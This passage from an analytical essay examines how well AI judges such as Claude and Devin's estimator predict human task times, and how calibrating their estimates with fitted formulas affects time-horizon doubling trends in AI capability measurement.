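| Liu and colleagues, Cybench | Challenge text, category, tools and labelled difficulty | An experienced competitor working alone | Six time ranges | Minutes, with a breakdown |

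Only one of these set-ups includes real tasks with their measured times as worked examples. The time ranges in the other prompts are the researchers' own idea of what easy and hard tasks look like. Even a note on formatting can hint at an answer. The ticket prompt's example numbers are 0.3, 1.6 and 15 hours, which is a believable range for software tickets.

The workers that judges are asked to imagine differ from each other and from METR's baseliners, who are new to each problem. Anthropic's prompt describes a professional who has all the relevant context. METR's comparison of maintainers with contractors showed that such context can make a small job many times quicker. None of these studies tested whether a judge's estimate rises by a similar factor when the prompt describes a newcomer instead. The few issues that METR timed with both groups could be used to check this. A judge that applies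 the instruction correctly should give a newcomer many times longer for a five-minute fix, but only a little longer for a job that takes a day.

### Estimating before and after the work

A task description leaves out much of what determines how long the work takes. A bug report rarely includes the location of the fault, the number of files the fix will change or whether the obvious solution works. The judge can see all of this if it reads the record of a finished session. Anthropic's conversation prompt and a judge that METR has built for transcripts of coding work both use this approach.

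But such a record shows how an AI did the task, and the AI may have skipped a search that a person would have needed, or written ten pages where a person would have written two. The record may also indicate how long the AI took, and a judge could scale up that time without assessing the work.

An experiment by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) shows how much models can depend on such evidence. For *AgentTime*, a benchmark of how well AI agents estimate and control their own working time, they asked three agents how long the runs they had just finished had taken. When the session included time cues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed timestamps and other cues, it was off by a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by about 2.6. Much of this error came from short exam questions. Without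 those, the agents were typically off by factors of between 1.4 and 2.0.

That experiment tested estimates of the AI's time, and nobody has run the same test on estimates of human time. If the same thing happens with those, a task would appear to get shorter whenever models became faster, even though a person would need as long as before. Removing timestamps before the judge reads a transcript is an easy but incomplete precaution, because the transcript's length is also a clue. In an earlier study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, the number of visible events in a Claude Code session had a correlation of 0.91 with the session's duration, slightly higher than the correlation for the agent's own report.

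More evidence doesn't always improve the forecasts, either. The same researchers asked two agents to forecast how long they would need to rebuild a program. The agents first saw only the task, then also the documentation, and finally also got a sandbox where they could try the program. Neither agent's forecasts became consistently more accurate, and Sol predicted a longer time with each addition.

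### A thousand tickets

The most informative accuracy test covers only estimates made in advance. Anthropic took 1,000 tickets from open-source projects that use the issue tracker JIRA, each with a developer's initial estimate and the time the developer eventually logged. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, estimated the time from only the ticket's title and description.

| Estimates by | Rank correlation with logged time | Log correlation with logged time |
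|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers'. That is a fair description of how well they rank the tickets by time, but it understates the gap in how well they predict the spacing between those times. A straight-line fit to the developers' estimates accounts for 45% of the variation in log times, and a fit to Claude's accounts for 21% (these figures are the squared log correlations). Knowing the developer's estimate for a ticket narrows the spread of likely times, on a logarithmic scale, by about a quarter, while knowing Claude's narrows it by about a tenth.

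The comparison puts Claude at a disadvantage because the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tickets took. The developers' estimates may also look more accurate than they were, because a developer who estimated four hours may stop after four hours, or record four hours even if the work took longer or shorter.

The test probably understates Claude's accuracy a little, because logged times also depend on who did the work and how carefully they recorded it. If those differences accounted for a quarter of the variation in logged times, a judge that knew exactly how long each ticket typically takes would reach a log correlation of only 0.87, and Claude's 0.46 would correspond to about 0.53 against the typical times. That is still too low to make single estimates reliable.

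Claude's estimates were also squeezed towards the middle. They were too long for short tickets, too short for long ones, and too long overall. Some squeezing should be expected from any estimator with little information. If a description barely distinguishes a one-hour ticket from a ten-hour one, the guess with the smallest average error is somewhere in between. But squeezing every estimate by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale leaves both correlations unchanged, so squeezing doesn't explain why Claude did worse than the developers. Claude was also worse at distinguishing between tickets.

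The ten examples should have helped most with the general level and spread of the times, since they show what logged hours in such projects look like. They raised the log correlation by 0.02 and lowered the rank correlation by 0.05. With 1,000 tickets, the sampling error of each correlation is around 0.03, so both changes may be due to chance. Sonnet 4.5 had higher correlations than the older Sonnet 4. Judges built on current models may well do better than either.

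The ticket test is weaker evidence of how well Anthropic's judge works for its intended purpose. Anthropic's published findings rest on the conversation prompt, which gives the model a whole transcript, a description of the worker and room to reason, none of which the ticket prompt provides. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that it lacks real-world data to check the conversation estimates.

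### Agreement between wordings

For the conversations, Anthropic could check only whether the estimates stayed consistent when the prompt's wording changed. It had Claude estimate human times for 1,800 conversations using several versions of the prompt. In one version, Claude estimated the time for an "employee with appropriate skills", and in another, for a human worker competent in the relevant field. The log correlations between versions ranged from 0.89 to 0.93.

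These figures show that Claude's estimates are consistent, but not whether they are accurate. A judge that allowed ten seconds for each word in a conversation would give the same estimates under every wording of the prompt, even if they had little to do with working time. Both versions of the prompt go to the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge, so its mistakes recur instead of cancelling out.

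Low agreement between wordings would have been more informative, because a judge whose answers change at random with the wording can't be accurate. Under the usual assumptions of test theory, a measure's correlation with the truth can't exceed the square root of its correlation with a repeat of itself. With an agreement of 0.89, the correlation with the truth can be at most 0.94. Claude's correlation on the tickets was far lower, at 0.46, which suggests that wording contributes little to the error, although the 0.89 comes from conversations rather than tickets.

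A correlation is also unaffected by any change that multiplies all the estimates by the same factor. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that replacing "complete" with "finish" in their question shifted forecasts by 11% for Fable 5 and 7% for Sol, and replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" shifted them by about 3%. These effects are small, but the wordings are near-synonyms. High agreement between them doesn't mean that the judge can distinguish a prompt that gives the worker all the relevant context from one that makes the worker a newcomer.

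### Bug fixes and security challenges

Liu and colleagues compared their two judges with human data on two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, both judges' estimates fell in a narrow range and distinguished poorly between the longer time categories.

Errors in the human estimates may explain part of this disagreement. METR's contractors typically took far longer on issues in the shortest category than the annotators had estimated, so a judge that estimates half an hour for such an issue disagrees with the annotators but would have been about right for the contractors. These errors can't explain why the judges failed to separate the longer categories, because METR's small check supported the annotations there.

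On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges from four security competitions, both models ranked the challenges roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times. The human data are first-solve times, which come from the fastest team, while the prompt asked about an experienced competitor working alone. A correct answer to the prompt would usually be longer than the fastest team's time, so the results don't show how much of the overestimate was real error.

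The judges' correct ordering also needs to be interpreted with some care, because they could see each challenge's labelled difficulty. Comparing their ranking with one based on the labels alone would show how much the judges added. Liu and colleagues also left out every challenge that no model had solved, because their method can't place such tasks reliably, so the test doesn't show whether the judges can rank the hardest ones.

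Both comparisons used a single prompt and did not correct the judge's estimates afterwards. A formula fitted to known times could remove a constant overestimate like the one on Cybench. It could also spread out estimates that span too narrow a range, but it could not recover differences between tasks that the estimates did not reflect.

### Whose time the model estimates

Fable 5 and Sol estimate different times for a task depending on who is doing it, so they don't simply give one stock duration for each kind of task. In 4,100 fresh sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked them how long a task would take the model itself, another frontier AI agent or a skilled human professional. Fable's estimates for the human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Both models expected to be slightly faster than the other AI agent.

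The gap also depended on the task. The models estimated that they would have little or no speed advantage over a person on short tasks, but would be roughly ten times faster on long ones. On OSWorld's desktop tasks they estimated that the person would be faster, which fits METR's finding that models are weak at this kind of work. So the estimates differ between workers in a sensible direction. The study didn't compare the estimates for people with measured human times, so we don't know whether the differences are the right size.

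Researchers can check a model's estimates of its own time much more easily, since they only have to run it. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) did this with 68 short tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times, often because they predicted minutes for work that took seconds. Garikaparthi's explanation is that the models have learned from their training data how long tasks take people, but have no access to their own speed, which depends on the hardware and the network. This is mildly encouraging for using models to judge human time, since their training data covers it.

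In another of Garikaparthi's experiments, GPT-5 compared 11 pairs of tasks in which the one labelled as more complex finished sooner. It identified the slower task in only two pairs, fewer than expected from guessing, so it seems to judge time by how hard a task sounds. How hard a task sounds is often a fair guide to how long it takes a person, but not for jobs that are easy to describe and slow to do, such as the METR issue that required only simple comments across ten files.

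Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measure squeezing by the slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of forecast and actual times. A slope of 1 means that a task that takes twice as long gets a forecast twice as long, and a slope of 0 means that every task gets the same forecast on average. Two agents forecasting how long they would need to rebuild programs predicted about an hour and a half for almost everything, so their slopes were only 0.24 and 0.19. In the main study, with newer agents and 222 tasks of many kinds, the slopes were 0.89 for Fable 5.1 and Sol and 1.12 for Astra.

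The newer agents may be better forecasters, but the tasks in the second set were also easier to tell apart. They ranged from single exam questions to research projects, which obviously take longer. Tests of how well AI judges estimate human time have the same problem. If the tasks run from three seconds to eight hours, the judge's estimates will correlate highly with the actual times even if it can't distinguish a four-hour task from a 16-hour one. The time horizons of the strongest models depend on distinctions of that kind.

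### Remembered answers

When asked how long a task would take a skilled human, the models in AgentTime sometimes named the person who had first done it, but they listed the steps involved when asked about themselves. One of the most extreme gaps between the two estimates was for rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua. Fable 5 estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a human, and Sol estimated 240 and 250,000.

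The two models' estimates of the human time are each a little over 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. They differ by only 4%, although the models come from rival companies and no human baseline exists for the job. Both models may have drawn on text about the project's history, or both may have defaulted to two working years as a round number. The paper doesn't establish which explanation is right.

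If they did use the project's history, they estimated the time for a different task. The first developer of a program has to decide what it should do, experiment with designs and respond to users, perhaps alongside another job. The benchmark task provides a working program to copy, along with its documentation. The original development time may therefore be a poor guide to how long a copy would take, even if the model recalls it correctly.

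A judge can also do well on a test because it has memorized the answers. SWE-bench Verified's time categories, Cybench's first-solve times and METR's task data have all been published, so they may be in a model's training data. A model that memorized them could do well without being able to estimate the length of an unfamiliar task, and a judge is most useful for tasks that nobody has timed. Anthropic's tickets came from open-source projects and could also have been in Claude's training data, though the log correlation of 0.46 suggests that Claude hadn't memorized many of the recorded hours.

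A judge can reasonably draw on memory, as long as its estimate responds to the task it is given. The developers in Anthropic's test knew how long similar tickets had taken, and that knowledge is a large part of what makes an experienced estimator. Researchers could test a judge by changing a well-known task. If the prompt asked for LuaJIT without its compiler, the estimate should fall sharply, but if it only gave LuaJIT an invented name, the estimate should hardly change. The safest test uses tasks written after the model's training ended, whose human times are unpublished. Searching a model's explanations for names, as in AgentTime, catches only the memories the model mentions.

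### Rating features other than time

Two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so even a perfect estimate of human time would leave some of that difficulty unexplained. METR compared benchmarks and found much shorter time horizons for navigating screens than for software. It expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

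The same is true to a lesser extent within METR's own suite. Across the whole suite, Liu and colleagues found that human time accounts for 81% of the variation in the difficulty they inferred from models' results, but the relationship appears weaker within each of the suite's three parts. According to chelsea, a LessWrong commenter whose figures nobody seems to have checked, human time accounts for 48% of the variation in HCAST, 27% in the set of very short tasks and 1% in RE-Bench. The RE-Bench figure means little because its problems hardly differ in length, but the other two suggest that the strong overall relationship comes partly from comparing tasks that take seconds with tasks that take hours.

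An AI judge could also rate what makes a task hard besides its length. The blog post *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* describes a thorough attempt, in which GPT-5.4 rated about 25 features of METR's HCAST and RE-Bench tasks from inside their environments, with the tools a model would have when attempting them. Most features were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model can check its score with little effort, whether a mistake would be hard to undo, and whether known methods are enough to solve the task. The author then calculated how much better or worse four leading models did on each task than its length predicted, and looked for features that explained the difference.

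The result was mostly negative. The three features the author had named in advance as the most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. Among the wider set, only the question about known methods reached statistical significance, barely, and on one of three measures. The author still believes that models are much stronger at some kinds of task than others, and suggests several reasons the analysis could have missed it. METR's tasks may be too similar, since they are all software tasks that a program can score. The author checked few of the judge's ratings by hand, and found some of the definitions vague. Errors in the human times would also make any effect harder to detect, because the analysis starts from what each task's length predicts.

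*Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried, 2026) uses a judge's ratings to predict how likely an agent is to succeed on a new task. It builds on item response theory, a statistical method that infers task difficulty and model ability together from a table of successes and failures. The ordinary method can't estimate the difficulty of a task that no model has attempted, so the paper replaces each task's identity with features that a language model extracts from the problem statement, code, tests and solution. This doesn't conflict with the negative result on METR's tasks, because the blog post examined what features add once length is known. Ge and colleagues use features to predict success overall, and some of those features probably reflect how long the work takes.

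*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (August 2026) objects to this use of language models because their ratings can differ from one run to the next, which makes results hard to reproduce. It instead predicts agents' success from fixed properties of the reference fix, the repository and the issue text, which a program can compute identically every time. Some of these properties exist only once somebody has solved the task, so neither this method nor a judge that reads the solution can be used on month-long tasks that nobody has completed.

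Features like these have no natural unit, so they can't replace hours on METR's chart. They could still show whether the long tasks in a collection differ from the short ones in ways other than length. If the longest tasks also had the clearest specifications and the most convenient automatic tests, models would do better on them than on ordinary work of the same length, and the models' estimated time horizons would be too long even if every human time were correct.

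## Calibrating a judge, and what its errors do to a trend

If an AI judge misestimates how long tasks take people, the error distorts the doubling time when its factor changes with task length, but not when the factor is the same for every task. Calibration corrects both kinds of error with a formula fitted to tasks whose human times are known.

### Fitting and testing the correction

Researchers begin with tasks that people have timed, ideally a random sample of the tasks they want the judge to estimate. They set some aside for testing and use the rest to improve the prompt. Once the prompt is final, they fit a straight line that predicts the logarithm of the human time from the logarithm of the judge's estimate:

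log h = a + c × log m

Here h is the human time, m is the judge's raw estimate, and a and c are fitted. Without logarithms, the equation is h = A × m^c, where A is the number whose logarithm is a. If c is 1, the correction multiplies every estimate by A. If c is below 1, the raw estimates exaggerate the differences between tasks, and the correction shrinks them. With a c of 0.5, for example, a raw estimate four times as long corresponds to a task twice as long.

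The researchers then apply the formula to the tasks they set aside. The log correlation on those tasks, which the formula can't improve, shows how well the judge distinguishes between tasks. The average error shows whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so the researchers should also check the average error separately for short and long estimates, and for different types of task. When they check by length, they should group tasks by estimated time, because grouping by true time makes even a well-calibrated judge look biased.

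Nutrition researchers use the same procedure to correct what people report eating. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* warns that it requires a straight-line relation and errors of constant spread, often after taking logarithms. Human task times are an imperfect reference measurement, so results that rely on them also need a sensitivity analysis. Random noise in the times adds scatter without biasing the slope of the line. But if people estimated the times, and overestimated short tasks while underestimating long ones, c comes out too low.

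Including reference times in the prompt, as Liu and colleagues did, may improve the judge's raw estimates. A fitted correction is still needed, because the judge may not use the reference times properly.

### A vendor's judge, step by step

Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) gives a detailed worked example. The company sells Devin, an autonomous coding agent, and built its judge to tell customers how much engineering work Devin had done for them, so it has an interest in the result. It asked 126 users to look back at 258 finished sessions and estimate how long each would have taken without Devin. Nobody did the work by hand, so the human times are also estimates.

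The judge reads the user's messages, the record of the agent's actions, any resulting code and background on the codebase. Its instructions are to follow the path a person would have taken, ignoring the agent's detours, and to count only work that the user hadn't specified. It assumes this person is an engineer with the necessary expertise and, unless the session suggests otherwise, typical familiarity with the code. The company refined the prompt on 25 sessions and kept the other 233 for testing.

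On the test sessions, the log correlation between the judge's estimates and the users' was 0.74, and about half of the judge's estimates were within a factor of two of the users'. The judge did better when it saw the whole session. It accounted for 54% of the variation in log times on the full test set, while the number of changed lines alone accounted for 27% where line counts were available. A version of the judge that saw only the agent's edits fell between the two.

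Cognition compares its 0.74 with the 0.46 that Anthropic's judge reached on tickets, and attributes the difference to richer information. That is probably part of the reason, but the two judges were also checked against different kinds of data. Anthropic used hours that developers had logged, whereas Devin's users made their estimates from the same finished session that the judge read. A session that looked like a lot of work could have misled both the users and the judge in the same way.

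The judge's raw estimates were too short. The fitted correction is

h = 2.28 × m^0.923

For a raw estimate of 10 hours, m^0.923 is about 8.4, and multiplying by 2.28 gives 19.1 hours. The formula has no stated unit, but hours fit the other published figures. Because the exponent isn't 1, the coefficient depends on the unit, and the same correction in minutes would be about 3.13 × m^0.923. The company also fitted a single multiplier, 2.08, which agrees with the formula at a raw estimate of about 3.3. Two lines fitted to the same data in this way agree at the average (geometric mean) estimate, and 3.3 is a believable average for these sessions in hours but not in minutes.

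Replacing the formula with the single multiplier changed every accuracy figure by at most 0.01, so the data are weak evidence on whether c is 0.923 or 1. The company doesn't state which sessions it used to fit the line. If it used all 233 test sessions, the published statistics imply a 95% interval for c of roughly 0.81 to 1.03, which would widen somewhat after allowing for users who contributed several sessions. If it used only the 25 development sessions, the interval would be about 0.56 to 1.29. The company reports that no systematic error remained after the correction, but if it fitted and checked the line on the same sessions, the average error had to be zero. The correlation of 0.74 doesn't have this problem, since the correction hardly affects it.

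Calibration also changes whose time the estimates represent. The prompt describes a deliberately conservative reference, an engineer who already has every skill the task needs. The correction then roughly doubles the estimates to match the times users reported, which may include time some users spent learning an unfamiliar framework. Similarly, METR's baseliners were new to each problem, so a judge calibrated on their times would estimate a newcomer's time, even if its prompt described an insider.

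### Why corrected estimates add up to too little

Even after the correction, the users' estimates added up to 1.4 times as many hours as the judge's. Such a gap is expected when working with logarithms. Cognition gives the example of a judge whose estimates are equally likely to be twice or half the true time. When it estimates two hours, the true time is equally likely to be one hour or four. Those errors balance on a logarithmic scale, but the mean of one and four is 2.5 hours, 25% above the estimate. Over many such tasks, the true total would also be 25% above the judge's total.

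The company deliberately leaves the gap uncorrected, so its total is an underestimate. Multiplying the total by 1.4 would close the gap for these sessions, but the right factor depends on the spread of the errors, which may differ elsewhere. The problem affects totals of hours saved but not time horizons, because the success curve uses logarithms of task length. It can also distort the trend in those totals. If errors are larger on long sessions and sessions are getting longer, the shortfall grows and the total appears to rise more slowly than it really does.

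Adding up more sessions doesn't remove all the random error either, although the company expects errors to cancel as sessions accumulate. More than half of the remaining disagreement came from differences between users rather than between sessions of the same user. Some users consistently gave longer times than the judge, and others shorter. If all of a customer's sessions come from ten equally active users, the published spread implies that the total could easily differ by a quarter from what those users would report, however many sessions they ran.

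### From a judge's errors to a doubling time

Suppose that true task length t and raw estimate m are related by

log t = α + c × log m + error

where the error is independent of m and equally likely to be positive or negative by any given amount. A model with a true time horizon of H succeeds half the time on tasks of length H. Among tasks that share the same raw estimate, the errors balance, so the model's average success is one half where α + c × log m equals log H. Its time horizon on the judge's scale, M, therefore satisfies

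log M = (log H − α) / c

If H doubles every T months, log H rises by log 2 in that time and log M rises by (log 2) / c. M therefore doubles every c × T months. The constant α affects the level of M but not how fast M grows.

The table shows this for an invented model series whose true time horizon doubles every six months.

| | True time horizon | Raw estimates twice too long (c = 1) | Raw estimates with c = 0.8 | Raw estimates with c = 1.25 |
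|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| After 6 months | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2.4 hours | 1.7 hours |
| After 12 months | 4 hours | 8 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.0 hours |
| After 18 months | 8 hours | 16 hours | 13.5 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Doubling time | 6 months | 6 months | 4.8 months | 7.5 months |

If c is 0.923, as in Cognition's formula, raw estimates would make a six-month doubling time look like about five and a half months. Calibrating the estimates removes this distortion if c is right. But if the interval for c were 0.81 to 1.03, the doubling time would still be uncertain by about 12% in either direction, not counting any uncertainty about the models.

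The derivation holds only if c is the same at every length. If c were 0.9 for tasks under an hour and 1.2 for longer ones, the measured doubling time would grow by a third as models moved from the shorter tasks to the longer, and steady progress would look like a slowdown.

It also needs the same mix of tasks throughout. A judge might be right about software tasks but estimate three times too long for research tasks. If the short tasks in a collection are mostly software and the long ones mostly research, the measured progress from short to long tasks will include more than one and a half doublings that never happened. Calibrating the judge on a collection with the same mix would remove most of this error, but calibrating it on software tasks alone would leave the error in place.

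Finally, the judge's errors must not depend on how well models do on the tasks. An AI judge could easily break this condition by giving longer times to tasks that are hard for AI and shorter times to tasks that are easy for it, regardless of how long they take people. Models would then appear to progress more slowly than they really do, and a formula fitted to human times wouldn't correct this.

Calibration can make results worse when its assumptions fail. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* estimated the effect of visceral fat on insulin resistance, using waist size as a stand-in for the fat. The estimated effect was 27% with measured fat, 30% with uncorrected waist size, and 67% after standard calibration on a random sample. A likely reason is that waist size is related to insulin resistance for reasons other than visceral fat.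 A judge's estimate may similarly be related to model success for reasons other than human time.

### Squeezed estimates don't reveal c

Anthropic's judge squeezed its ticket estimates towards the middle, as any judge with little information would. Squeezing also occurs when c is exactly 1, so it doesn't show that c is above 1 or that a trend based on such estimates would be too slow.

A hypothetical collection has equal numbers of four kinds of task. The first two kinds look alike but take one hour and four hours, and the judge estimates two hours for both. The other two also look alike but take four hours and 16 hours, and the judge estimates eight hours for both. The judge overestimates every one-hour task and underestimates every 16-hour task, but in each pair the geometric mean of the true times equals the estimate. Tasks with an estimate four times as long therefore typically take four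 times as long, so c is 1 and the doubling time needs no correction.

The apparent squeezing comes from reading the relation backwards. Let b be the slope of a line that predicts the judge's log estimate from the log true time. In the example, b is 0.5. The two slopes are linked by

b × c = r_log²

so squeezing (a b below 1) is compatible with a c above, below or equal to 1. The slopes in the AgentTime study of how well agents forecast their own working time are of this backward kind and can't be used as c.

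Cognition's judge shows how misleading b can be. A log correlation of 0.74 and a c of 0.923 imply a b of about 0.59, if both describe the same sessions. A session that truly took twice as long therefore got a raw estimate only about 1.5 times as long. The fitted correction narrows the range of the raw estimates slightly further, even though they already look severely squeezed. Fitting the line backwards and inverting it would have given an exponent of 1.68 instead of 0.923, and made the doubling time about 80% too long.

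Anthropic suggests that real differences in task length may be larger than those it reports. This is right for individual tasks, because their true times vary more than cautious estimates do, but it need not be true of average differences between groups of tasks. The log correlation of 0.46 on the tickets means that the slopes b and c multiply to about 0.21, so if b was 0.21, c was 1. Anthropic hasn't published either slope.

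In Berkson error, the true values scatter around the recorded ones, as they do around a good prediction. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* gives the example of a radon study that assigned people without their own readings the average for their area. In classical error, the recorded values scatter around the true ones, as they do with an imprecise instrument. Arslan (2026), in *Berkson Error*, simulated both for an effect whose true size was 0.8. The estimates averaged 0.54 over 1,000 simulations with noisy measurements, and 0.80 with predictions from a regression. When he used two related predictions together but fitted each separately, the estimated effects were 0.67 and 0.53, while the true values were 0.6 and 0.4. Fitting the predictions jointly removed the error. An analysis that combines judged time with other judged features of a task would need to calibrate them together.

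Timing a few people produces classical error, because each person is randomly faster or slower than typical. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that with bell-curve distributions, classical error magnifies any shift in log task length, while Berkson error leaves it unchanged. Noisy measured times therefore make progress look somewhat too fast. A calibrated judge's errors are Berkson errors, so it can give the right doubling time even if it is noisier than the measured times on every task.

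### How noise affects METR's own time horizons

In March 2026 METR estimated how noisy its task lengths are. It concluded from tasks with several successful baselines that 80% of individual times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length. It also compared experts' estimates with later baselines for the same tasks, and found that 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, half of the estimates are within about a factor of two. Devin's judge was about as accurate, but it was compared only with estimates from Devin's users.

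Noise in the recorded task lengths probably makes the 50% time horizons of the strongest models too long, because the longest recorded lengths are more likely than others to be overestimates. It probably also makes 80% time horizons too short. When a long task's recorded length is too short, models fail where the curve predicts near-certain success, and this lowers the 80% time horizon more than the opposite error raises it.

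METR estimated the size of the effect in two ways. Capping every task length at eight hours lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by 10–15%. The other method, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds extra noise to the task lengths, measures how the time horizon changes and extrapolates back to zero noise. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. When the curve had the same slope for every model, the initial estimate was lower and SIMEX reduced it by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. Adding as much noise as the data probably already contain increased time horizons by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

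METR suggests a rough correction of 30% to the strongest models' 50% time horizons, but can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. The noise made little difference to the estimates for models before Claude Opus 4.5. Other choices in the analysis matter about as much.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent 50% time horizons | Effect on recent 80% time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two either way | Also included in the published intervals |
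| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Mostly lower |
| Noise in task lengths | About 30% lower (0–60%) | About 20% higher (0–50%) |

The 40% fall for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from a few RE-Bench tasks that the model did very well on. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and most alternative analyses stayed within its published intervals.

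The 30% correction may be too large, because SIMEX assumes classical error. Zhao shows that under Berkson error the added noise produces the same rising pattern as under classical error, so extrapolating backwards corrects for a bias that doesn't exist. The errors in an expert's best guess could be closer to Berkson error, and METR relies on expert estimates for most of its longest tasks. If so, METR's argument that the longest recorded lengths are exaggerated would be much weaker, unless the experts' guesses are too high for some other reason. SIMEX would be equally unsuitable for a well-calibrated AI judge.

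Corrections of this size change the level much more than the trend. Over seven doublings, cutting only the last time horizon by 30% removes about half a doubling and lengthens the doubling time, measured from the first point to the last, by about 8%. A 60% cut would lengthen it by about 23%. The doubling time from a line fitted through all the models would usually change less.

### WeirdML: a trend with almost no human data

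WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, shows what an AI judge can and can't provide when there are almost no human data. One task is to train a program to recognise which of five shapes is hidden in a cloud of points. Paying people would have cost too much, so GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 estimated how long the median AI researcher would need, without AI help, to reach each of five scores on every task, from 25% to 95%. The prompt described the task, the rules and the researcher's tools in detail, and included programs that models had written for the task and those programs' scores.

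Using these estimates, he fitted time horizons to ten successive leading models. They rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a doubling time of 4.8 months (3.8 to 5.8). The four judges disagreed, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Before looking at their answers, he had estimated the times for three of the tasks himself. His figures were lower by a factor of three for the lowest score and eight for the highest.

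Calibrating on those estimates lowered the time horizons by factors of three to eight and lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months (4.4 to 6.8). The doubling time lengthened, as the derivation above implies, because the author made larger corrections for tasks with higher scores, which take longer. In his view, then, the judges exaggerated the differences between short and long tasks. The ratio of the two doubling times corresponds to a c of about 0.84.

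The author regards the trend as much more reliable than the level. That is fair, since the level moved several-fold and the doubling time by only about a fifth. But the calibration rests on one person's guesses about three tasks he never timed. The true c could be well outside the range implied by his guesses. He computed the intervals by resampling the 17 tasks, which can't detect an error that all his guesses share.

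A check that needs no human times was less reassuring. If human time measures difficulty for AI consistently, a model should have the same time horizon whether one uses only the low scores or only the high ones. For GPT-5, the high scores gave a shorter time horizon, and calibration widened the gap. The calibrated times may be worse than the raw ones, or human time may not measure difficulty for AI consistently across scores. The author points out that a task that needs a clever idea and little code can take a person as long as one that needs a lot of routine code, and AI has a large advantage on the second.

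Another problem is that the judges saw example programs only for score ranges that some model had reached, so they had less information for judging the hardest targets. Their errors may therefore depend on how well models do, but the derivation assumes that they don't.

### Beyond the longest timed task, and beyond the first judge

Testing the strongest models requires tasks longer than nearly all those that people have timed, so a calibration formula has to extrapolate to lengths without human data. Small differences between formulas then become large. At a raw estimate of 10 hours, Cognition's formula gives 19 hours and its single multiplier gives 21. At a raw estimate of 160 hours, they give 247 and 333 hours. Both fit the company's data about equally well, and nobody would know which was closer for month-long work.

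That comparison still assumes that the line stays straight. Nguyen and Fithian similarly see no reason to expect the roughly straight relation between human time and difficulty for AI to continue beyond METR's longest current tasks. It could become unusually flat or steep, and checks based on a linear model wouldn't detect the change. A time horizon of several weeks based on a judge would thus depend on two extrapolations, one from the judge's estimate to human time and one from human time to difficulty for AI, and each relation could bend at a different point.

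A few measured times at the far end would help more than many in the middle. For a given number of tasks, timing those with the shortest and longest estimates gives the most precise value of c, but researchers also need to time some tasks in between to see whether the line bends. Choosing tasks by the judge's estimate is safe, but choosing by true time, or keeping only the tasks that people finished, can tilt the line.

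Changing the judge creates a break in the series, because each model and each version of a prompt has its own α and c. Suppose a new judge gives estimates twice as long as the old one and researchers use it only for newly added long tasks. The newest models could then appear to gain up to one extra doubling, or about four months of progress at the 131-day doubling time METR measured since 2023. To avoid this, the researchers would have the new judge estimate all the old tasks too and refit the correction on the timed ones. If they also want to compare the two judges on new tasks, they would have to do so before the developer retires the old one.

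A newer judge is also more likely to have memorized how long people took on the calibration tasks, so the researchers should keep some of those times unpublished.

### A few human times and many judged ones

Calibration uses human times to correct the judge and then relies on the corrected estimates. *Prediction-powered inference* instead uses both kinds of data in the final result. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator for an average. Applied to task lengths, with log times throughout, it is

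estimate = λ × (average judged time of the untimed tasks) + average over the timed tasks of (human time − λ × judged time)

The last part measures the judge's error on tasks where the truth is known, and uses it to correct the average for the many tasks where it isn't. As an invented example, suppose λ is 1 and the judge's estimates for 1,000 untimed tasks have a geometric mean of 32 minutes. If people typically took twice as long as the judge estimated on 50 timed tasks, the combined estimate is 64 minutes.

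For any fixed λ, the result is right on average even if the judge is biased. A well-chosen λ also makes it at least as precise as using the human times alone. With many more untimed tasks than timed ones, the best λ reduces the variance by a fraction r_log². A judge with a log correlation of 0.74 would make 50 timed tasks about as informative as 110. With a log correlation of 0.46, they would be about as informative as 63, so a weak judge doesn't save much human timing.

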